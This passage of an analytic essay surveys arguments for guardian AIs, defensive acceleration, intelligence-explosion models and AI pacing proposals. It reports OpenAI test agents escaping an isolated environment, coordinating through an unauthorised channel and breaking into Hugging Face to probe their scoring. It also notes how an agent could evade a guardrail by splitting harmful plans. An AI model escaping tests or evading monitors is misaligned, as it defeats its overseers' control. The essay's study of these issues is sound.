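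Much of this dispute is about how fast governments can move. Supporters of pivotal acts tend to think that governments won't believe the evidence in time. In the comments under Soares (2022), *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, one commenter recalled that strategists had developed the main ideas of nuclear deterrence by about 1960 and that the superpowers signed an arms control agreement in 1972. Negotiators needed only about two years for New START, a later nuclear treaty. Another commenter expected perhaps one year, or at most five, between the first AI to match top scientists and the point after which people could no longer keep up. If he is right, diplomats who start when the danger is obvious could negotiate a treaty like New START but would have no time to develop the ideas behind it.

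Soares also addresses the worry that a pivotal act would let a few people decide everyone's future. He agrees that they shouldn't, and says the group should end the immediate danger and then hand over the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago. But someone has to make the group hand over its power. Soares hopes that anyone competent enough to solve alignment will also be wise enough to give up that power, and notes that the researchers he knows take equality for granted. This isn't very reassuring, because those researchers may work for a company or government whose leaders don't share that view.

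### A nanny with a time limit

Goertzel's *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity until it's better understood?* (2012) proposes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, and would also work to end disease and scarcity. It would be programmed not to change its goals, increase its own intelligence quickly, or do things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance. It would also be programmed to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

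The Nanny is meant to give people time to understand what they are doing before machines far exceed them. It is the only guardian here designed to delay other AI and then give up its role. Because its intelligence is limited, it is also easier to imagine people checking its work, at least at first.

The Nanny's limits would be hard to enforce because they are goals inside the machine. It would decide what most people would oppose, and it would control the police if people disagreed with its decision. A mistake in its goals would be hard to correct, because one of them is to keep its goals unchanged. Nobody could test the 200-year limit in advance. After a machine had run the hospitals, factories and police for several generations, people might not want it to leave while it still worked, and they might be unable to take over if it failed.

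Goertzel presented the AI Nanny as an option worth studying, not a settled plan. It still requires developers to build an aligned AGI before anyone builds a dangerous one, so Yudkowsky's doubts about whether they can do so also apply to it.

### A guardrail without goals

Bengio agrees that people may need very capable AI to protect them from other AI, but denies that the protector must be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe Scientist AI, the system without goals of its own that resembles Karnofsky's tool. One part produces theories that could explain what the system has observed, and another uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

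A developer can use Scientist AI as a guardrail by connecting it to an agent. Before each action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the agent's software blocks the action if the probability is above some limit.

Suppose an agent wants to install a program on a hospital's computers. Scientist AI has two theories about what the program does. It gives the first a probability of 90%, and under that theory the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. It gives the second a probability of 10%, and under that one the chance is 20%. The overall chance of harm is:

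0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the installation, even though the installation would be almost harmless if the more likely theory were true. A system that relied only on that theory would have allowed it. This is why Bengio wants the guardrail to consider several theories.

An agent could still get around the guardrail by dividing a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent, so the guardrail has to judge plans as well as single actions. It also has to be at least as good at predicting as the agent is at deceiving. Its main limitation is that it protects people only from agents whose developers have installed it. A reckless company could leave it out to save money, and a criminal certainly would. Scientist AI is therefore a good defence against accidents in careful laboratories, but protecting against everyone else also requires laws or other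 defences, which it might help researchers design.

### Defence in many hands

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distrusts anyone who would own a guardian AI about as much as he distrusts dangerous AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and spreading them widely so that no single group controls the defence. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software that is hard to hack, and systems that help people judge what is true.

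Buterin had also asked his followers on Twitter whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group have a monopoly on it. He ran nine polls, each naming a different group, and the majority chose the delay every time. People who follow a founder of Ethereum probably dislike central control more than most, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They do show that fear of a single guardian is common among technology enthusiasts.

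Widespread defence has practical advantages that don't depend on superintelligence. An air filter protects a school from an engineered virus, whoever made the virus, and from ordinary flu in the meantime. If one brand of filter doesn't work, schools with other brands are still protected. Even Yudkowsky described a milder future in which many friendly AIs of roughly human ability hold ordinary positions in society. Such an AI might willingly design defences against dangerous nanotechnology but refuse to design weapons.

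But air filters would not stop an AI that could invent many different weapons, and Buterin accepts that widespread defence may not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that industrial AI chips should need regular authorisation from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. This shared control resembles Critch's immune system more than a world of independent defenders.

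### What the numbers show

A simple calculation shows why a defence is attractive. Suppose 20 groups each run a powerful AI, and each AI independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a defence stops 90% of attempts, each AI's chance falls to 0.5%, and the chance of no catastrophe rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

Several defences can do even better, but only to the extent that they fail in different ways. If three defences each miss 10% of attempts and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same attempt only once in 1,000 times, so the chance of no catastrophe is 99.9%. But if all three use the same AI model, they may all miss the same attempts. The second and third then add nothing, and the chance of no catastrophe stays at about 90%.

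The dangerous systems may also fail together. Suppose the 20 AIs are copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that all of them attempt a catastrophe and a 95% chance that none does. The chance of avoiding catastrophe without any defence is then 95%, which is much better than 36%. But the defence adds little, because it has to stop all 20 attempts. Even if its failures are independent, its chance of doing so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which raises the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to only 95.6%.

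A guardian powerful enough to stop other AIs could also cause a catastrophe itself:

| Situation | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20 independent AIs, no defence | 36% |
| The same AIs, with a harmless defence that stops 90% of attempts | 90% |
| The same defence, with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself | 86% |
| The same defence, with a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe itself | 36% |

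A guardian has to be surprisingly dangerous to cancel its whole benefit, as it does in the last row. With these numbers, a guardian with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would still be better than none, which makes Yudkowsky's willingness to accept such odds easier to understand.

The conclusion changes if the other AIs are less dangerous. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is then about 90% without a guardian and 99% with one, so a guardian is worth having only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 9%. Two people can therefore agree about how safe a guardian is but disagree about whether to build it, because one thinks the other AIs are more dangerous.

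All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. This uncertainty matters more for a single guardian, such as a Sysop, than for a school's air filters, because the school can remove the filters if the estimates are wrong, but nobody can remove a Sysop.

### Anthropic and the race

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, is the clearest case of a company that builds powerful AI because it thinks powerful AI is dangerous. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that researchers can study some safety problems only in the most capable models, so a laboratory that cares about safety needs to have them. The company has also long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for careful developers to be among the leaders, where they can influence laws and industry practices.

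Anthropic's argument puts a company in the role of the friendly guardian. The company hopes to make its rivals safer by example and to learn things that all of them can use, but it doesn't plan to disable them.

A careful company at the frontier is also one more competitor, a danger Anthropic was aware of. It finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially held it back for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the industry. By the time it released Claude in 2023, other companies' models had narrowed the gap. That September, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough.

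Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

There is a respectable case for the change. Anthropic's rivals had not all made a comparable promise. If the most careful of three equally advanced companies pauses while the other two continue, the lead passes to a less careful company, which could make a catastrophe more likely.

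But every company can reason this way. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, though both might have preferred to. Requiring a significant lead therefore prevents a pause when it would be most useful, and OpenAI's old pledge to assist a rival had a similar flaw. If each company believes the other is less careful, that is enough for both to continue, and at least one of them must be wrong.

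Yudkowsky had built the same pressure into his own plan 25 years earlier. He wanted a self-improving AI to have a counter that would interrupt it if it changed too quickly. If it normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it might stop improving itself after 50,000 that the programmers hadn't approved, so that they could catch up. But he added that any such slowdown should be brief, and briefer still if other projects were close behind, which would leave the programmers less time to check the AI.

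Anthropic's later conduct is more mixed than its policy suggests. In August 2026 it said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in September its chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. A company that only wanted to win would have had little reason to do either. Still, under the 2023 promise outsiders knew in advance when Anthropic would stop, and now they have to rely much more on its judgement at the time. Defence has become a reason to keep going whenever a rival is close, though not necessarily to go as fast as possible. Nobody can say whether the industry would have moved more slowly without Anthropic.

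### When the threat comes from inside

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. People who argue for a guardian usually assume that the dangerous AI will belong to somebody else, such as a careless company or a hostile state, but in this case it belonged to the company running the test.

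METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. That is a trivial motive for breaking into a company, and it fits the old warning that a machine needn't be hostile to do harm. The attack also makes the assumption of 20 independent systems look optimistic, because hundreds of agents from one developer took part and a defender can't treat them as separate risks.

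The incident weakens the claim that a developer can protect the world simply by building AGI first. A guardian AI may have to stop another AI that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, so it needs to be good at this too. Its developer has to test those skills, and OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test. The incident was not a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that AI agents want to seize power.

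Anthropic had the same problem despite its concern for safety. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly.

The order of discovery supports Buterin's case for many defenders rather than one guardian. Hugging Face, the target, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had the best access to the agents, but worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

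## Bringing about a technological singularity

People who want a guardian AI hope to prevent or control an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Others have wanted to start one because they expected the resulting machines to solve every other problem.

### Good's last invention

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the process in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to human extermination. He wrote that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

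Good's best-known version of the argument is an article that many writers date to 1965 (Good, 1966). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

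People who quote this passage often leave out the condition. Gizmodo points out that they also tend to leave out the article's opening sentence, where Good claims that human survival depends on building the machine early. That sentence makes the article a statement of purpose as well as a forecast.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because only a machine that is already docile can be relied on for honest advice about how to control it. Its builders therefore have to solve most of the problem before they can ask for help. Good (1962) had noticed a related difficulty, that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one because it would then be replaced. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

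Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence. According to his biographer James Barrat, he wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

### Predicting a singularity and wanting one

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. The thirty years ended in 2023, though Vinge also gave a wider range, from 2005 to 2030.

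Vinge predicted a singularity without recommending one. He thought it was impossible to prevent, since any country or company that held back would lose to a competitor that didn't. He also asked how people might survive it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity and looks forward to it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dated it to 2045, and he kept that date in a 2024 sequel. He expects people to merge with machines, whereas I. J. Good expected machines to leave people far behind. In Kurzweil's account, tiny devices in the brain would connect it to computers elsewhere and eventually make people a million times more intelligent.

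Adding machine intelligence to the human brain would spare people from competing with a separate species of machine, but it would not remove the problem of the machine's goals. If the added part did a million times as much thinking as the original brain, the person would depend on it about as heavily as on any other superintelligence, and would need the same assurance that its goals matched their own.

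The changing meaning of "singularity" has made these positions hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, recalled that the word first meant a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and then infinities again. A person can expect a singularity in any of these senses without wanting one, so it is a purpose only for someone who wants it and builds AI to bring it about.

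### A plan revised by its author

Yudkowsky once wanted AI to bring about a technological singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) used the name "Singularitarian" for someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to do so. On January 1, 2000, he announced a plan with a target date of 2010. He explained in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that open-source AI would spark an AI industry, which would lead to the singularity.

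Yudkowsky's plan changed within the year. He helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he warned that much of it had become obsolete. He wrote that the institute did not intend to develop AI by an open-source method and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. His aim was still to bring about a singularity.

Yudkowsky's larger change came in 2001, when his work on friendly AI separated the goal of creating a mind at or above human level from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. He later wrote that he had once expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what was right and do it, which would have made speed nearly all that mattered. Once he no longer believed this, working faster could mean bringing about a disaster sooner.

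Yudkowsky eventually gave up the word "singularity" as well. On his website, he tells readers to forget it, because it has picked up unsavoury connotations, and to think about minds smarter than human ones. He still expected machines to surpass people, but he no longer thought this was good in itself.

### A growth equation

A simple equation shows why Good expected an explosion and what could prevent one:

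dI/dt = I^r

Here, I is the intelligence of the AI systems that do AI research, starting at 1, and t is time in years. The left side is the rate at which I grows. The exponent r measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further improvement. Doubling intelligence multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, and about 2.8 when r is 1.5.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
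|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

With r = 0.5, intelligence keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each quadrupling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three months. Infinitely many quadruplings then fit into two years, so the equation's solution goes to infinity at the two-year mark, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

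Good's argument that a better designer designs better machines shows only that r is above zero, not that it is above 1. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", which r represents. These returns are how much further ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself.

Three things could lower r. As in biology, experiments take time however clever the researcher is. In AI they also need computer chips, and smarter programs don't by themselves make a factory produce more chips. Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches but may not be able to reach the high ones.

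Growth can also look explosive and then level off. The economist Robin Hanson collected responses to Vinge in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, and one contributor remarked that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity. Suppose r = 1.5 and friction subtracts 0.1 × I² from the rate of growth. When I is 1, growth falls only from 1 to 0.9, but when I is 100, the growth and friction terms both equal 1,000 and growth stops. Growth speeds up for more than two years, until I passes 56, and an observer who looked only at the curve during that time could easily mistake it for an explosion.

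The equation can't forecast progress because nobody knows r, which would probably change as some kinds of research became easier and others didn't. There is also no natural unit for I. If I doubles every year, its growth is exponential, but an index that rises by ten points with every doubling would show the same progress as a straight line. A report that AI is improving "exponentially" may therefore reflect the choice of index as much as the AI's progress.

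### Is the feedback strong enough?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) replaced the single exponent with several that researchers might be able to measure. Their main quantity is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability.

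Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, so that AI contributes more to research. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly speeds up the discovery of further gains by 0.3%. It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is:

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

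This total corresponds to r. Because it is below 1, growth slows unless developers keep adding people or chips. If AI became twice as useful in research, the 0.8 would become 1.6 and the total would be 1.1. Progress would then accelerate without more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a modest change in one link can move the total above 1.

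Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough calculation with real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and that the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

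Even an acceleration past the threshold might not last. If AI speeds up only some stages of research, the others will limit the whole process, as the loan officer's check limited the bank. Hanson makes a similar argument from history in *Fund UberTool?*. Groups of tools have often improved one another, but these bursts of improvement usually ran out quickly, and he counts no more than three that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This is a fair reason to expect most bursts to end early, though the three exceptions show that some can continue long enough to have a large effect.

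Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could become superb at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve much less at medicine or management. In that case, an explosion in AI research might not soon bring the benefits some people want from a singularity, such as medical cures.

Fast progress alone doesn't prove that feedback is responsible. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and most of that growth reflects investment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to further progress greater than itself in later development cycles. Progress can be rapid with a number below 1 if developers keep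 spending more. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can begin while there are still few cases.

### Automating AI research before anything else

This purpose is unusual in requiring builders to automate AI research before other uses. A laboratory that wanted cures could start with biology, and one that wanted a good adviser could start with conversation. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automated workforces of the leading laboratories will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and that their only objective will be to make themselves smarter. But automating AI research doesn't prove that a laboratory wants a singularity, since programmers are expensive and AI developers naturally begin with the work they know best.

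Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Its index runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges two weaknesses in the measure: there is no standard method, and AI systems helped rate the work of AI systems.

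Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, a project would take 74% of the time, so the pace would rise by only about 35%. To double the pace, AI would have to make half the work instantaneous.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to around $600 a day in late August. The chart measures how much researchers use the agents, not what they discover with them. In the same month, 22 researchers published a paper that included some tentative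 extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Some researchers think the companies exaggerate. When Anthropic warned in June that AI might come to build itself, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't see much cause for concern (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He thinks the increase in AI-written code suggests that the technology is helpful, which is a reasonable reading of the code figures. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to dismiss, but it also measures work done, and nobody has published a good measure of what the work achieved.

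Automating AI research first also changes who checks the next system. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action, and another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 cases a week reached a person. At that ratio, people can still set the rules, but they see very little of the work.

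### Steering towards an unknown end

A purpose normally helps people choose between designs. Someone who wants a bridge, for example, can reject a design that would collapse. But if a singularity is the point beyond which forecasts fail, nobody can say which design leads to a better one. Worse, the purpose taken literally would be achieved even if machines surpassed people in 2030 and killed them all in 2031.

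Vinge answered that people can influence the start of a process even when they can't see its end. He called people "the initiators", free to set initial conditions that make some outcomes less hostile than others. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* adds that people might be like ants compared with the new minds and still predict some simple facts about how those minds will behave.

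Chess supports this reply up to a point. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the moves, since that would take a grandmaster's skill, but he can predict that he will lose, because he knows the grandmaster is trying to win. People could make a similar prediction about a superintelligence only if they knew its goals.

So the reply works, but only with a second purpose, because steering requires people to prefer some futures to others, such as ones in which they survive and can still change their minds. The singularity is then at most a means to those futures, which is roughly what Yudkowsky concluded. Steering also takes time, and whether people should slow AI down to gain that time became the main dispute of late 2026.

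### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down AI development, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. His first reason is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, though progress can speed up a good deal without doubling its pace.

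Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei did not want to halt training, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it would be of little use because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists Altman, Musk and Hassabis among those who agreed that a slower pace was needed.

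On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

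When r = 1.5 in the growth equation, growth reaches infinity in a finite time only because each quadrupling of intelligence takes half as long as the one before. If each quadrupling is a new generation of AI, the 90-day wait between generations allows only about four a year, which prevents this. But four quadruplings would still multiply intelligence by 256 in a year, because the wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the exact number of days. So does another of Amodei's principles, under which authorities could block models above certain capability thresholds if their safety had not kept up. OpenAI's proposed limit on the gap between machines and people has a similar aim.

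Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, far more than any company produces, so for now the trial mostly gives researchers time to study a model before it helps build another.

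### The accelerationist answer

Accelerationists think people should speed up technology. The best-known group, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began online in 2022, and its founders argued that competition and growth would handle the dangers better than central control. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down is wrong because people would die whom AI could have saved, and he considered those deaths a form of murder.

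About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. That is 0.075% of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Anyone who puts that chance at several per cent and thinks a year of safety research would reduce it noticeably should accept the delay.

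Accelerationists can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the delay would make anyone safer. A rule would have to be based on something measurable, but AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Someone would also have to enforce the rule. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

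Other opponents doubt the companies' motives. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes the investor Michael Burry, who called the appeals self-serving because a slowdown protects the companies already ahead. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and said they could agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it. Burry may be right about who benefits, but a rule that helps its supporters can still be good. Sacks's point is stronger because the two companies could do more without waiting for a law, though an agreement between them wouldn't bind Google or xAI.

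Some people who want fast AI progress also want to pace frontier development. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This is plausible because a serious accident could lead governments to ban far more work than a waiting period would delay.

China poses the hardest objection for Amodei to answer, because he also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Trump rejected a slowdown on similar grounds. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to observe a 90-day wait, and each wait delayed the next model by the full 90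 days, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. Amodei therefore wants export controls on chips to continue alongside the speed limit, so that Chinese developers slow down even if they don't agree to.

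## Transforming the noosphere and creating a successor to humanity

People who want a technological singularity usually expect it to break with everything that came before. Others see AI as the next stage of a process that began with life on Earth. They call the present stage the noosphere, or sphere of thought, which grew out of the biosphere, the sphere of living things. Some of them want AGI to help people think together, while others want it to replace humanity.

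### What Vernadsky and Teilhard meant

The word "noosphere" comes from Paris in the 1920s, where the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin knew each other's ideas. They gave the word different meanings.

Vernadsky was describing the Earth's surface. Living things had changed the planet long before people existed, for example by adding oxygen to the air, and he argued that human reason had become a geological force too. In an essay from the 1940s he gave the example of aluminium, which almost never occurs in nature as a pure metal but which factories now make in any quantity. He admitted that he couldn't explain how thought, which isn't a form of energy, changes matter. Part of the answer may be that thought directs energy from elsewhere, as when a lorry driver decides where twenty tonnes will go while the engine does nearly all the work.

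In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after he died in 1955, Teilhard argued that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. He thought that because the Earth is round and its population grows, people can't keep moving apart, so they are forced into contact and begin to think together. In 1947 he counted radio, television and electronic computers among the means of doing this. He expected this convergence to end at an "Omega Point", where minds would unite without losing their individuality. He identified Omega with Christ and argued that it must already exist, because it draws evolution towards itself.

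Vernadsky and Teilhard both believed that evolution had a direction and that human thought was adding a new layer to the planet. But only Teilhard's noosphere develops towards a final state. The difference matters for AI. If unconscious machines ran every mine and farm, they would still leave traces of organised industry in the rocks, but Teilhard would presumably have called that future a failure because nobody would be thinking.

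### From the noosphere to the global brain

Heylighen, who doubts that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, is also a leading theorist of the global brain. This is the idea that people and machines linked by networks form one planetary information-processing system. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed a way for the World Wide Web to learn from its users:

1. When someone follows a link from page A to page B, the link becomes stronger.
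2. If she goes on from B to C, the network also strengthens a direct link from A to C.
3. The network strengthens the return link from B to A as well.
4. It shows the strongest links first.

They tested this on a network of 150 common English nouns. The links were random at first, but as volunteers chose which word to visit next, the network came to connect words with related meanings. No single user had planned the result. A weakness of the method is that links at the top of the list attract more clicks because of their position.

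Goertzel added AGI to this picture. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (Schmalzried, 2025) describes Goertzel's hope that AGI within decentralised networks would help humanity solve more problems without giving any one group control. Schmalzried connects both the global brain and Goertzel's proposals to Teilhard's noosphere, but warns that such analogies are not empirical proof. The warning is needed because a network can be connected like a brain without being able to think.

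### Goertzel and Pitt's case for a tight link

According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), Heylighen regards engineered AGI as a side issue because he sees the network itself as the important new intelligence. Goertzel and Pitt disagree, because they expect self-improving AGI to become far more intelligent than any system in which people play a significant part. They also doubt that anyone can guarantee that such an AGI will be friendly, so they look for ways to improve the odds, such as linking AGI tightly to the global brain while it is still developing.

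The link has several parts:

- The AGI searches the web and specialised databases, which gives it access to much of what people know.
- It controls characters in online games and virtual worlds, where it learns language by acting alongside people.
- Many people in those worlds tell it whether it is behaving well. The opinions of players whom others seek out could count for more.
- Its builders use questionnaires, social media and sites like Wikipedia to find out what people value, and they use the results to set the AGI's highest goals.

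Goertzel and Pitt think an AGI that rewrites its own program in isolation is more likely to develop in an unexpected direction. If it consults people along the way, those people can object before it has gone far. Goertzel and Pitt note that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", or sealing an AI off from the world. They concede that consultation would slow self-improvement and works only if the AGI has a strong built-in desire to consult. This condition weakens their argument, since builders must already have partly aligned the AGI before consultation can help align it.

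The plan also requires people to agree on what the AGI should want. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt would rather people did most of this themselves, through discussion, and they want a "blend" of views instead of an average. Suppose half a town wants to keep a wood for walking and half wants to sell the timber. An average would mean felling half the wood, which might please nobody. A blend might mean felling a few trees each year and keeping the paths open. A blend succeeds only if everyone agrees that it includes enough of what they care about.

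That condition becomes hard to meet as the number of groups grows. If each of 100 groups independently has a 99% chance of accepting a blend, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 groups it is about 0.004%. The condition for a blend for all humanity would therefore have to be weaker than universal agreement.

Goertzel and Pitt recognise that the internet often makes agreement harder, because people gather with others who think alike, exchange very short messages, and see what software predicts they will like. Goertzel and Pitt recommend that people with conflicting views work through detailed scenarios of the future together, a method that helped opponents talk to each other at the end of apartheid in South Africa. They also suggest that an AGI could moderate such discussions. But an AGI that moderates a discussion of its own goals can influence those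 goals, even if it only decides whose comment to summarise first.

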